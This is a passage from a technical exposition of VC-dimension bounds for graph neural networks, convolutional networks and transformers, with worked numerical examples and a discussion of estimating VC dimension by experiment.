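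where the sum runs over the neighbours $u$ of $v$, the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the vector $c$ contain the weights, and $\varphi$ applies the activation function. After $L$ rounds the network adds up the states of all the nodes and applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the result, which labels the whole graph. For tasks such as finding the fraudulent accounts in a network of payments, it labels each node separately.

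In a chain of three atoms, the first atom's state depends on the second atom after one round and on the third after two. Unfolding gives a feedforward network with $L$ layers. Each layer contains one copy of the cell for every node, so the network has $LNk$ units. Adding nodes to the graph makes the layers wider but doesn't add weights.

Franco Scarselli, Marco Gori and others introduced the original graph neural network in a 2009 paper. The model uses the same weights in every round and repeats the update until the states stop changing. The update has to be a contraction to guarantee that they do. Most modern graph networks instead run a fixed number of rounds, with separate weights for each.

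### Bounds for the original model

Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner (2018), in *The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of graph and recursive neural networks*, derived upper bounds for the original graph neural network model and found them comparable to those for recurrent networks. D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2025), in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, list these bounds with earlier ones, including Hammer's for recursive networks, all without constant factors.

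| Activation function | Recurrent, $T$ steps | Recursive, $N$ nodes | Original graph network, $N$ nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | $WT$ | $WN$ | $W\log N$ |
| Piecewise polynomial | $W^2T$ | not listed | $W^2N\log N$ |
| Logistic sigmoid | $W^4T^2$ | $W^4N^2$ | $W^4N^2$ |

The bounds are similar because the unfolded networks have similar structures. A cell with $W$ weights appears once per step or once per node, and the proofs depend on the number of weights and copies but little on how the copies are connected. For sigmoid units, for example, the derivation is the same as for recurrent networks, with $N$ copies of the cell instead of $T$.

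The contraction requirement may explain why the entry $W\log N$ is so low. A chain is also a graph, and recurrent networks with polynomial units of degree 2 or more can reach a VC dimension of order $WT$. But a polynomial can be a contraction for all possible states only if it is linear in them. The final states then solve a system of linear equations, one for each component of each node's state. They are therefore ratios of polynomials in the weights whose degree is proportional to $N$, and Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem gives $W\log N$. The entry should thus be compared with the VC dimension of linear recurrent networks, which is $O(W\log T)$.

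### Do more nodes help?

Scarselli and colleagues also say their result suggests that generalisation improves with the number of connected nodes. This is puzzling, because all three of their bounds increase with $N$.

The remark makes more sense when the task is to label nodes. A graph with $N$ nodes then supplies up to $N$ labeled examples, and the VC inequality depends mainly on the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. For polynomial units this ratio is proportional to $(\log N)/N$, so the guarantee improves as graphs grow. For piecewise polynomial units it is proportional to $\log N$, and for sigmoid units to $N$, so the guarantee gets worse. Even for polynomial units the guarantee may not apply, because the inequality requires independent examples, and the nodes of one graph influence each other's states and often have related labels.

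When the task is to label whole graphs, a larger graph is still only one example, and the bounds give no reason to expect larger graphs to improve generalisation. They don't prove that larger graphs make it worse either, since an upper bound can grow while the VC dimension stays the same. In the 2025 paper, D'Inverno and colleagues distinguish variety within each graph, which raises the bound, from variety across the training set, which supplies more distinct examples.

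For linear networks that label the nodes of one fixed graph, the structure of the graph can matter more than its size. Esser, Chennuru Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2021), in *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, give the VC dimension as the smallest of three numbers: the rank of the adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes are connected), the number of features per node and the size of the smallest hidden layer. The first two limit the VC dimension because the possible lists of outputs on all the nodes lie in a linear space whose dimension is at most either number. For example, if every node is connected to all nodes, including itself, the rank is 1 and all nodes get the same output. The third number is a limit only if the earlier weights are fixed. If all the weights can change, their product can be any list of weights on the features, even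 when a hidden layer has only one unit.

### The Weisfeiler–Leman colouring test

Graph networks that label whole graphs cannot separate certain pairs of different graphs, whatever their weights. Networks on vectors don't have this limitation. In 1968 Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published a procedure for testing whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes, and this procedure identifies the pairs that graph networks cannot separate.

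Every node starts with a colour that stands for its label, or all nodes start with the same colour if there are no labels. In each round, two nodes that share a colour continue to share one only if their neighbours had the same colours, counted with repetitions. The procedure stops when a round no longer splits any group of nodes. If at any point one graph has more nodes of some colour than the other, the two graphs are different.

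The test needs one round to separate a chain of four nodes from a star with one centre and three outer nodes. The chain has two nodes with one neighbour and two with two neighbours, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one with three. The test cannot separate a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all twelve share one colour in every round.

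A graph network's update uses the same information as a round of colouring, namely a node's own state and the collection of its neighbours' states. Nodes that have the same colour after $t$ rounds therefore have the same state after $t$ layers, whatever the weights. A network must give the ring and the two triangles the same label, so it can't shatter any set that contains both. In 2019 two groups, led by Christopher Morris and Keyulu Xu, independently proved the converse, that a graph network with suitable weights and enough width can separate any graphs that the test separates.

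### Counting distinguishable graphs

*WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for this correspondence. It covers the class of all graph networks with $L$ layers, of any width, on graphs with at most $n$ nodes and a fixed number of yes-or-no features per node. The VC dimension of this class equals the largest number of such graphs that $L$ rounds of the colouring test can tell apart from one another.

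The VC dimension can't be larger than the number of graphs the test can distinguish, because a class that shatters a set must be able to give any two members different labels, which is impossible if the test can't separate them. To show that it can't be smaller, Morris and colleagues use a network wide enough to reproduce the colours on all the graphs at once. A final layer can then assign any label to each graph based on its colours.

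Without node features, there are seven different graphs with at most three nodes. One round separates them all by the number of neighbours of each node, so the VC dimension for one layer is 7. With up to four nodes there are 18 graphs, again all separable in one round, and the VC dimension is 18. The VC dimension increases rapidly with $n$ and is infinite if the size of the graphs is not limited.

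This formula describes the expressive power of the whole family, and the networks that reach it can be very large, with width proportional to $n$ times the number of graphs. For a fixed architecture, the precision of the weights is often the relevant limit. Morris and colleagues constructed graph networks with two layers, width two and weights of order $b$ bits whose VC dimension is exactly $b$. With unlimited precision and graphs of any size, even this architecture has infinite VC dimension. For weights of $b$ bits, the general bound $bW$ still applies, and the construction shows that the VC dimension can grow with $b$.

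### One layer and one parameter

*A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (Daniëls and Geerts, 2024) reduces the construction to a single layer with one number per node and one adjustable parameter, $\gamma$. The network stores the labels in the binary digits of $\gamma$ and looks them up by comparing $\gamma$ with the number of neighbours of each node.

A set of $b$ graphs that the network shatters can be built from the whole numbers from 0 to $2^b-1$. Graph $j$ consists of separate stars, one for each number $q$ in this range whose $j$-th binary digit, counting from the right, is 1. The centre of the star for $q$ has $q+2$ neighbours. At each node, the network subtracts the number of neighbours from $\gamma$ and applies an activation function that, on whole numbers, equals 1 at $-2$ and 0 everywhere else. The centre of the star for $q$ therefore outputs 1 exactly when $q = \gamma$,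 and the outer nodes, which have one neighbour each, always output 0. The outputs in graph $j$ add up to 1 if the graph has a star for $\gamma$ and 0 if not, which is the $j$-th digit of $\gamma$.

For $b = 2$, the first graph has a star with three outer nodes for 1 and a star with five for 3. The second graph has a star with four outer nodes for 2 and a star with five for 3.

| $\gamma$ | Star that matches | Label of graph 1 | Label of graph 2 |
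|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | three outer nodes, in graph 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | four outer nodes, in graph 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | five outer nodes, in both | 1 | 1 |

The construction works for any $b$, so the VC dimension is infinite, but the graphs must be very large. To shatter ten graphs, each needs between 264,000 and 394,000 nodes, and to shatter twenty, even the smallest needs more than 270 billion. The number of shattered graphs grows only like $\tfrac12\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of nodes per graph, whereas in the recurrent case the number of shattered inputs can grow in proportion to $T$.

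Daniëls and Geerts similarly prove that small networks can have infinite VC dimension when the activation function is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Their proof uses a modified sine as the activation function. They store the labels $x_1,\ldots,x_b$ in $\gamma = \sum_k x_k/4^k$ and show that $\sin(4^j\tfrac{\pi}{2}\gamma)$ is at least $2/3$ if $x_j = 1$ and at most $1/2$ if $x_j = 0$. They study such small networks because Bravo and colleagues proved that a network with one number per node can match the colouring test on graphs of any size if its activation function is analytic and not a polynomial.

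This second result relies on the sine's endless oscillation, so it is not evidence about the standard sigmoid. The star-graph result does carry over to the sigmoid, because the difference between two very steep sigmoid units can approximate the spike. Sigmoid graph networks of fixed size therefore also have a VC dimension of at least order $\log N$.

### Colours in place of nodes

Because nodes of the same colour always have the same state, we can merge them without changing what the network computes. The merged graph has one node per colour, and its connections record how many neighbours of each colour a node has. Morris and colleagues use this to obtain bounds for networks of fixed size, on graphs that can have any number of nodes but at most $u$ colours each. For ReLU networks with $L$ layers, their bound is

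$$d = O(LW\log(uW)).$$

The proof unfolds the network on the merged graph into a feedforward network and applies the layer-by-layer argument of Bartlett and colleagues. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of colours, because extra colours widen the layers but don't add any. D'Inverno and colleagues' table gives this bound without the factor $L$. The logarithmic dependence is unavoidable, because Morris and colleagues shatter $b$ graphs that have on the order of $2^b$ colours.

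For a ReLU network with five layers, 64 numbers per node and 41,345 weights, the explicit feedforward formula, with one copy of the cell per colour, gives a bound on the VC dimension of about 3.7 million for graphs with up to 30 colours. Allowing a hundred times as many colours raises the bound only to 4.9 million. However, if each weight has 32 bits, counting the possible settings of the weights gives a bound of 1.3 million for graphs of any size and any number of colours.

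For sigmoid units, D'Inverno and colleagues extended the Pfaffian method from the original model to modern graph networks. They treat every component of every node's state in every layer as an extra unknown. The leading term of their bound is

$$W^2(LNk+1)^2,$$

which is at most of order $W^4N^2$. Since $W$ itself grows like $Lk^2$, doubling the number of layers multiplies the bound by about 16, and doubling the width $k$ multiplies it by about 64. For the network with 41,345 weights and graphs of 30 nodes, the leading term is $1.6\times10^{17}$, compared with 3.7 million for ReLUs.

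Colours can replace nodes here too. The formula then uses $C$, the total number of colours in a graph summed over all rounds, in place of $LN$. This can lower the bound greatly for symmetric graphs. In a ring of a million nodes without labels, every node has the same colour in every round, so over five rounds $C$ is 5 where $LN$ is 5 million. Real molecules have much less symmetry. The 4,110 molecules that D'Inverno and colleagues analyse have about 122,700 atoms and 93,600 colours in total, with colours counted separately for each molecule. At that average ratio, the bound would fall by a factor of less than two.

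D'Inverno and colleagues prove no lower bound. The star graphs give one of order $\log N$, far below the upper bound's $N^2$. Like Karpinski and Macintyre, D'Inverno and colleagues attribute the size of the upper bound to the available mathematics rather than to the networks. This is plausible because, under the ReLU bound, large graphs raise the VC dimension by at most a logarithmic factor when the number of layers is fixed.

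### The accuracy gap in experiments

D'Inverno and colleagues also trained graph networks with tanh and arctan units to see whether the difference between training and test accuracy grows with the quantities in their bound. They used three public datasets with two classes each:

| Dataset | Task | Graphs | Average nodes | Average connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | enzyme or not | 1,113 | 39.06 | 72.82 |
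| NCI1 | active against lung cancer cells or not | 4,110 | 29.87 | 32.30 |
| PTC-MR | carcinogenic in rats or not | 344 | 14.29 | 14.69 |

D'Inverno and colleagues ran two series of experiments. In one, they fixed the width at 32 and varied the number of layers from 2 to 6. In the other, they used three layers and widths of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. They trained each network for 500 passes through the data and repeated each run ten times. The accuracy gap rose with both depth and width, which they describe as consistent with their bounds.

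The experiment and the bounds agree only in direction. Almost any measure of capacity increases with depth and width, so a bound proportional to $W$ would have agreed equally well. The experiment can't test the exponents. Going from width 8 to width 128 multiplies the sigmoid bound by about $16^6$, or 17 million, and the corresponding limit on the gap by about 4,000, while an actual gap can never exceed 1. The limit is also vacuous for every network tested. Even for the narrowest, with one feature per atom and molecules of 30 atoms, the bound's leading term is about 48 billion, while the largest dataset has 4,110 molecules. The experiment didn't measure the VC dimension, and D'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise formula linking it to the accuracy gap.

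They noticed that the gap grew faster with width on PTC-MR than on PROTEINS and suggested that larger graphs might make a network less prone to overfitting. That would fit the earlier remark about connected nodes. But PTC-MR also has less than a third as many graphs as PROTEINS, which by itself should widen the gap.

In a second experiment, D'Inverno and colleagues tested the role of colours by sorting the NCI1 molecules by the ratio of atoms to colours and dividing them into four groups. The first group had 27,667 atoms and 26,243 colours, and the last had 32,673 atoms and 16,348 colours. A tanh network with four layers and width 16, trained for 2,000 passes, had a larger accuracy gap on groups with more colours per atom, as the bound would suggest. However, the groups contain different molecules, and symmetric molecules may be easier or harder to classify than others.

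Morris and colleagues ran similar tests with ReLU networks. They trained on 90% of each dataset, tested on the rest and repeated this five times. With five layers, the results on the protein dataset ENZYMES and on NCI1 were as follows.

| Width | ENZYMES: training | ENZYMES: test | NCI1: training | NCI1: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.0% | 25.3% | 76.7% | 72.4% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 41.7% | 88.4% | 76.1% |
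| 256 | 98.2% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| 1,024 | 99.8% | 54.3% | 99.8% | 80.5% |

As the networks got wider, the gap on ENZYMES rose from about 6 to 45 percentage points, but test accuracy more than doubled. Between widths 256 and 1,024, the number of weights grew roughly sixteenfold, yet the results barely changed because training accuracy was already close to 100%.

They also compared the gap with the number of graphs the colouring test can tell apart in each dataset. On the MUTAGENICITY dataset, this number rose from 2,819 without any rounds to 4,317 after three, then stopped rising. For networks with the corresponding number of layers, the gap rose from 1.5 to 16.6 points and then levelled off. On MCF-7, another set of molecules, the number more than doubled, from 11,533 to 27,059 after four rounds, while the gap stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The networks trained on MCF-7 never got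 much above 92% accuracy on their training data, so they weren't using the additional power to separate graphs.

In their last experiment, Morris and colleagues gave the graphs random labels and measured how well three-layer networks could fit them, which comes closer to testing shattering. On graphs with 70 nodes, a network of width 4 couldn't get above 75% accuracy, while networks of width 64 and 256 fitted the labels almost perfectly. They wanted to test the effect of bit length, but varied width instead because other precisions are hard to simulate on standard hardware. A wider network also has more weights, so the result can't separate the effect of bit length from that of the number of weights. When they tried 64-bit weights, they saw no clear difference from 32-bit ones, and training with 16 bits was unstable.

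## Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter is a set of weights, for example one for every pixel of a 5 by 5 window, and the network applies the same weights at every position. A transformer likewise applies the same weights to every token of a text. In both cases the number of units grows with the size of the input, while the number of weights stays the same.

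### Shared filters

In the layer-by-layer count for ReLU networks, the number of free weights is the exponent and the number of units appears only in the base. A filter's weights therefore enter the exponent once, however many positions the network applies them to. With $W$ free weights, $L$ layers and $U$ units, counting every copy, the argument gives

$$d = O(WL\log U).$$

Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers*, adapted Bartlett and colleagues' proof in this way. Their networks apply several convolutional layers of ReLUs, compute a weighted sum at each position, and output the largest sum. Kohler and colleagues assume that the labelled images are independent and that the probability that an image contains an object is the maximum of the probabilities for its parts. Under further smoothness conditions, the classifier's error approaches the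 best possible error at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

Take images of 28 by 28 pixels and two layers of 32 filters, each covering 5 by 5 positions. The network has 26,496 weights and 31,232 hidden units. The explicit ReLU formula, with shared weights counted once, bounds its VC dimension at 1.24 million. If every copy of a filter had its own weights, there would be 10.7 million weights and the bound would be 507 million. Enlarging the images to 224 by 224 pixels gives 64 times as many pixels but raises the bound for the shared version only to 1.63 million. (Counting the settings of 32-bit weights gives 848,000 for any image size.)

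A convolutional network whose filters are as large as the image is an ordinary ReLU network, so the lower bound of order $WL\log(W/L)$ holds for some convolutional architectures. Nobody seems to have proved a matching lower bound for architectures with small filters.

### Group convolutions

Group convolutional networks apply their filters under shifts and other transformations, such as rotations. *On the VC dimension of deep group convolutional neural networks* (2024) extends the bound for ordinary convolutional networks to deep networks of this kind. A group of $r$ transformations gives about $r$ copies of each unit, so the layer-by-layer bound depends on $r$ through the logarithm.

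Building symmetry into a network, so that it must give an image and its transformed versions the same label, does not necessarily lower the VC dimension. *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks* (Petersen and Sepliarskaia, 2022) gives a counterexample with only two adjustable parameters, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The network applies a fixed filter under all $r$ transformations, adds $c_1$ to each result, applies a ReLU, sums the results, adds $c_2$ and outputs the sign.

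For each image, the sum is a piecewise linear function of $c_1$ with at most $r$ breakpoints. For $m$ images, the breakpoints divide the line of $c_1$ values into at most $mr+1$ intervals. Within an interval, the graph of each image's sum is a straight line, and $c_2$ sets the height that separates the two labels. The order of these $m$ lines changes at most $m(m-1)/2$ times, so each interval allows only about $m^2/2$ labelings. Shattering requires $2^m$ labelings in total, so $m$ can exceed $\log_2 r$ by only about $3\log_2 m$.

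Petersen and Sepliarskaia also construct filters that give a VC dimension of at least $\log_2 r - 2\log_2\log_2 r - 4$. For the roughly one million shifts of a 1,024 by 1,024 image that wraps around at the edges, the largest achievable VC dimension lies between 8 and 34. A linear classifier on the same pixels has a VC dimension of about a million. With an infinite group, suitable filters make the VC dimension arbitrarily large. More symmetry can therefore mean a larger VC dimension, but the effect is small for finite groups.

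### Softmax attention

In a transformer, attention compares each token with the others and gives each pair a score that depends on the network's weights. It then updates each token with an average of information from all the tokens, in which those with higher scores count more.

If $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$, the standard way to turn scores into shares of the average is the softmax,

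$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The attention scores in the first layer are polynomials in the weights, but their exponentials are not polynomials in any region of the weight space. Warren's lemma therefore doesn't apply, even if all the other units are ReLUs. With two tokens, the softmax output for each token is the logistic sigmoid of its score minus the other token's score, so transformers present the same difficulties as sigmoid networks.

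The theorem on programs with exponentials in Anthony and Bartlett's book still gives a finite bound on the VC dimension, as it does for LSTMs. For a program with $W$ parameters that evaluates at most $q$ exponentials, the bound's leading term is $(W(q+1))^2$.

A transformer layer usually runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. Each head needs one exponential for every pair of tokens. In a language model, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a text of $T$ tokens has $T(T+1)/2$ such pairs. With $L$ layers and $h$ heads per layer,

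$$q = \frac{LhT(T+1)}{2},$$

and the leading term of the bound is about $\tfrac14W^2L^2h^2T^4$. Doubling the length of the text multiplies it by 16.

A small transformer with two layers, four heads per layer, 100,000 weights and texts of 100 tokens evaluates 40,400 exponentials. The bound on its VC dimension is about $1.7\times10^{19}$, compared with 3.2 million from counting the settings of 32-bit weights. A simpler version of the theorem assumes that any step could be an exponential, and gives a bound of order $t^2W^2$ for a program that takes $t$ steps. This network takes over 20 million arithmetic steps, so the simpler version would give a bound of more than $10^{24}$. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) use the simpler version in *Indexing* to study what sequence models can compute.

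The theorem doesn't fully cover a standard transformer because its permitted operations don't include the square root, which transformers use in layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's numbers. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap by returning to Karpinski and Macintyre's method and treating each root, score and attention share as an extra unknown. For a fixed architecture, the resulting bound is $O(T^4)$, the same dependence on length as in the theorem.

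This bound limits what a transformer can compute even with infinitely precise weights. Some labelings of texts of length $T$ depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs. There are about $T^5/120$ possible combinations of counts, so a class that could compute every such labeling would shatter a set of that many texts, one for each combination. For large $T$ this exceeds any constant multiple of $T^4$, so no transformer architecture with a fixed positional encoding (the numbers that mark each token's position) can compute them all. *Indexing* and *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) use VC bounds for similar purposes. The latter shows that, for certain tasks, the size of a transformer with one attention layer must grow at least as fast as some power of the input length.

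### Hard attention

Replacing the softmax with a maximum removes the exponentials, and each token then attends only to the token with the highest score. Gurevych, Kohler and Şahin (2021), in *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer*, showed that a classifier of this type can avoid the usual slowdown of learning in high dimensions if the class probabilities are built up from functions of few variables.

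For such hard-attention transformers, Yang and colleagues determined the VC dimension almost exactly. Their upper bound is

$$d = O(WL\log(TW)).$$

The proof divides the weight space by the signs of the differences between attention scores and by which ReLUs are on. Each head has order $T^3$ such differences, one for every token and every pair of tokens it might attend to. Within a region, the highest-scoring tokens stay the same, so attention only copies or averages polynomials. The $T^3$ differences appear inside the logarithm, so they contribute only $3\log T$.

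The theorem covers networks with skip connections and any fixed positional encoding, but not networks with layer normalisation. With gated ReLUs, which multiply one input by the ReLU of another, the degree of the polynomials can double at each layer, and $L$ becomes $L^2$ in the bound.

Yang and colleagues prove their lower bound, $\Omega(WL\log(TW/L))$, by using attention to look up stored labels. Suppose the first eight of nine tokens stand for the numbers 0 to 7. In the $i$-th of three inputs, each of these eight tokens carries the $i$-th binary digit of its number, counting from the right. To give the three inputs the labels 1, 0 and 1, the network stores the number 5, which is 101 in binary. It gives the token for $t$ the score $2\times5t-t^2$, which is 25 for $t=5$, 24 for $t=4$ and $t=6$, and less for the others. Attention therefore selects the token for 5, which carries the desired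 label in each input.

One lookup in a text of $T$ tokens determines about $\log_2T$ labels. A single weight can store the addresses for $L$ lookups as digits in base $2T$. Each layer reads one address and shifts the next into position for the following layer. This is a form of bit extraction in which attention reads a group of binary digits at once.

### What remains open for softmax

A softmax with very large scores puts nearly all its weight on the best match. On a finite set of inputs it can therefore imitate the lookup construction, so the same lower bound holds for softmax. For a fixed number of weights, this leaves a gap between the known lower bound, of order $\log T$, and the known upper bound, of order $T^4$.

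Dooley and colleagues give a larger lower bound of order $T$ by adjusting the positional encoding. Their network finds the position whose number equals the count of 1s in the text and reads the label stored there. It can shatter $T$ texts with different numbers of 1s, but the encoding must then store $T$ freely chosen labels. If these labels count as parameters, $W$ grows with $T$ and the upper bound from the same proof rises to order $T^6$.

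The upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension also grow at very different rates with depth. In *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, He, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fix the width and the input length. The number of weights and the number of steps are then both proportional to the depth $L$, which gives an upper bound of order $L^4$. The ReLU networks contained in the transformer give a lower bound of order $L^2$. They use the upper bound to derive the minimum number of layers a transformer needs to approximate every function whose values change at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. For eight variables and an accuracy of 0.1, it needs at least about 100 layers, ignoring constants, whereas their construction uses about 100 million.

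Memorisation results give another kind of lower bound, because an architecture that can fit every labelling of $N$ texts shatters them. According to *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024), order $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough to memorise one next token for each of $N$ texts, up to logarithmic factors. A transformer with $W$ weights can therefore have a VC dimension of nearly order $W^2$. Storing $N$ arbitrary binary labels takes $N$ bits, so each of these $\sqrt N$ weights needs about $\sqrt N$ bits. For weights of fixed precision, *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) finds that some sets of $N$ texts require order $N$ parameters, with or without a chain of thought.

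Kajitsuka and Sato also prove that memorising every suitable set of $N$ texts takes at least order $\sqrt N$ parameters. This doesn't give an upper bound of order $W^2$ on the VC dimension, because a network has VC dimension at least $N$ if it can memorise every labelling of just one set of $N$ texts.

### The bounds for a language model

Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights Alibaba published in 2025, has 32.8 billion parameters in 64 layers with 64 attention heads each. Alibaba reports training it on 36 trillion tokens. The table applies the bounds to a yes-or-no question about a text of 32,768 tokens, such as whether the next token is a comma. The first two rows omit constants and lower-order terms, and the second is calculated as if the model used hard attention and ordinary ReLUs.

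| Assumption | Bound on the VC dimension | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, real-valued weights | $\tfrac14W^2L^2h^2T^4$ | $5\times10^{45}$ |
| Hard attention, real-valued weights | $WL\log_2(TW)$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Any attention, 16-bit weights | $16W$ | $5.2\times10^{11}$ |

Only the last figure, 525 billion, is smaller than the number of training tokens.

The weights have at most $2^{525\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and the formula for finite classes also covers next-token errors, since each prediction is either right or wrong. If the 36 trillion training tokens were independent examples, the formula would give a useful bound, and the error rate on new text could exceed the error rate on the training text by at most about 0.07.

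### Why tokens are not independent examples

Tokens in running text don't meet the independence condition. When a model predicts the 501st token of a document, its input contains the previous 500 tokens, which were the correct answers to earlier predictions. Tokens in one document also come from the same author and concern the same subject, and whole phrases often recur. Repeating a sentence a hundred times on a page produces a hundred times as many tokens, but hardly any more evidence about how the model will do on other pages.

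It is more defensible to treat whole documents, rather than tokens, as the independent examples, and Yang and colleagues' learning results likewise assume independent sequences. The error rate averaged over one document is between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies, with $m$ as the number of documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 36 billion of them, and the bound on the gap rises from 0.07 to 2.2, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the average document is shorter than about 200 tokens.

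Even documents are not fully independent, because websites copy from one another and one site can supply thousands of similar pages. A bound for this model therefore needs either a much shorter description of the trained network, as in compression bounds, or a way to draw valid conclusions from dependent tokens.

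## Measuring the VC dimension of a network by experiment

The proven bounds on the VC dimension of the threshold network with 784 inputs and 300 hidden units are 235,200 and about 4.6 million, and the bounds for sigmoid networks are much further apart. *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine* (Vapnik, Levin and LeCun, 1994) proposes estimating the VC dimension by experiment. The method is to train the classifier on artificial data and measure how large the difference between its error rates on two samples can be. The proof of the VC inequality uses the same difference, with an imaginary "ghost sample" as the second sample.

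### The procedure

With $m$ now standing for the number of examples in each of the two samples, the steps are:

1. Draw two samples of $m$ inputs each, and label every input by tossing a coin.
2. Flip all the labels in the second sample.
3. Train the classifier on the $2m$ examples together.
4. Restore the flipped labels, and record the difference between the error rates on the two samples.
5. Repeat with fresh samples and average the differences.
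6. Do all of this for several values of $m$, and find the $d$ whose theoretical curve fits the averages best.

Flipping the second sample's labels turns ordinary training into a search for the largest difference between the error rates on the two samples. A classifier that does well on the combined set gets the first sample right and the second sample wrong, judged by the original labels. If its training error on the combined set is $e$, the difference is $1-2e$.

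Suppose a linear classifier with ten inputs is trained with $m = 22$ and misclassifies 11 of the 44 examples, five in the first sample and six in the second. Its error rate on the first sample is 5/22. When the original labels of the second sample are restored, the 16 examples it had classified correctly there become errors, so its error rate on that sample is 16/22. The difference between the two rates is 0.5.

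Labels chosen by coin toss are still random after being flipped, so the experiment tests how well the class can fit $2m$ random labels. If training always found the best fit, the average difference would equal the Rademacher complexity, another common measure of capacity, of the class on $2m$ inputs.

### The fitted curve

Theory gives the rough shape of the curve. Write $\tau = m/d$. For $\tau$ up to one half, the two samples together contain at most $d$ inputs. A class that shatters them can fit any labels, so the difference is 1. Beyond that, the theoretical limit falls like $(\ln 2\tau+1)/\tau$ at first and like the square root of this expression for large $\tau$, with unknown constants in front. Vapnik and colleagues joined the two regimes in one formula, which McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, give as

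$$\Phi_d(m) = a\,\frac{\ln 2\tau+1}{\tau-c}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{b(\tau-c)}{\ln 2\tau+1}}+1\right)\quad\text{for }\tau\ge\tfrac12,$$

and $\Phi_d(m)=1$ for smaller $\tau$. The constants are $a = 0.16$, $b = 1.2$ and $c = 0.14927$. Vapnik and colleagues set $a$ and $b$ numerically, and $c$ makes the curve start from 1 at $\tau=\tfrac12$. That leaves $d$ as the only free parameter.

For the linear classifier with ten inputs, $d = 11$ and the curve gives 0.49 at $m = 22$, close to the 0.5 in the example.

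### Linear classifiers, where the answer is known

Vapnik and colleagues tested the method on several types of linear classifier, whose VC dimension is the number of inputs plus one. McDonald and colleagues report that the estimates matched this value and did not depend on how the data were generated.

Cover's count is the same for every set of $m$ points in general position, so the chance that a linear classifier can fit random labels perfectly is the same for almost any distribution of inputs. This helps to explain why the data mattered so little.

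The agreement with the true value is harder to explain, because the curve is too low for the best linear classifier. A unit with 784 inputs has $d = 785$ and can fit about 96% of all labelings of 1,500 points. With $m = 750$, the average largest difference is therefore at least 0.96, but the curve gives 0.74. An experimenter who used linear programming, which finds a perfect fit whenever one exists, would estimate a VC dimension of roughly 1,350 or more at this sample size.

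The curve suits a weaker training method much better. Least squares, a common way to train a linear classifier, minimises the squared difference between the weighted sum and a label of $+1$ or $-1$, which is not the same as minimising the number of mistakes. For normally distributed inputs and large $d$, a short calculation shows that the average difference after such training is about

$$2F\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{2m-d}}\right)-1,$$

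where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Examples per sample, $m$ | Fitted curve | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5d$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $d$ | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| $2d$ | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| $5d$ | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| $10d$ | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| $20d$ | 0.13 | 0.13 |

For the unit with 784 inputs and $m = 750$, least squares gives an estimate of about 720. So two training methods for the same class give estimates that differ by nearly a factor of two, and the better method gives the less accurate one. Success on linear classifiers shows that the constants fit a particular combination of class and training method, but it is weak evidence that they also fit a multilayer network.

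### Why the result is an effective VC dimension

The measured number, unlike the VC dimension, depends on the inputs and the training method, so Vapnik and his coauthors called it an effective VC dimension. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, a paper from the same period, describes three ways to lower the capacity of a linear classifier: simplifying the inputs, removing weights, and penalising large weights during training. All three reduce the effective dimension of the weight space, but only removing weights changes the architecture.

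The measured VC dimension can be legitimately lower when the inputs lie in a small subspace. Suppose that images have 784 pixels but all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. On these images, a linear classifier can do no more than one with 50 inputs, so the experiment should give about 51 instead of 785. If every future image also lies in that subspace, the VC inequality holds with $d = 51$, which gives a tighter bound.

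An experiment can underestimate the VC dimension if its random inputs look nothing like the sets that the network can shatter. For a threshold unit with $n$ weights of $\pm1$ and inputs of $\pm1$, *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* puts the VC dimension between $(n+3)/2$ and $n$. When $n$ is large, this is presumably well above the value for typical inputs, because exceptional sets of inputs determine the maximum. Deep ReLU networks that extract bits are an extreme case. They shatter inputs made of blocks with a single 1 in each, which an experiment with normally distributed inputs would never draw.

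An effective VC dimension is only useful if the generalisation gap follows a formula of the same algebraic form as the VC bound, with a smaller number in place of $d$. Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994), in *On the Effective VC Dimension*, questioned this assumption because the VC bound greatly overestimates the gap. They proposed a bound on the difference between the errors on a training set and on a particular test set, instead of the error on all possible data. This bound depends on both the data and the algorithm, is much tighter than the VC bound, and doesn't need the usual assumption of independent examples.

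### When training misses the best weights

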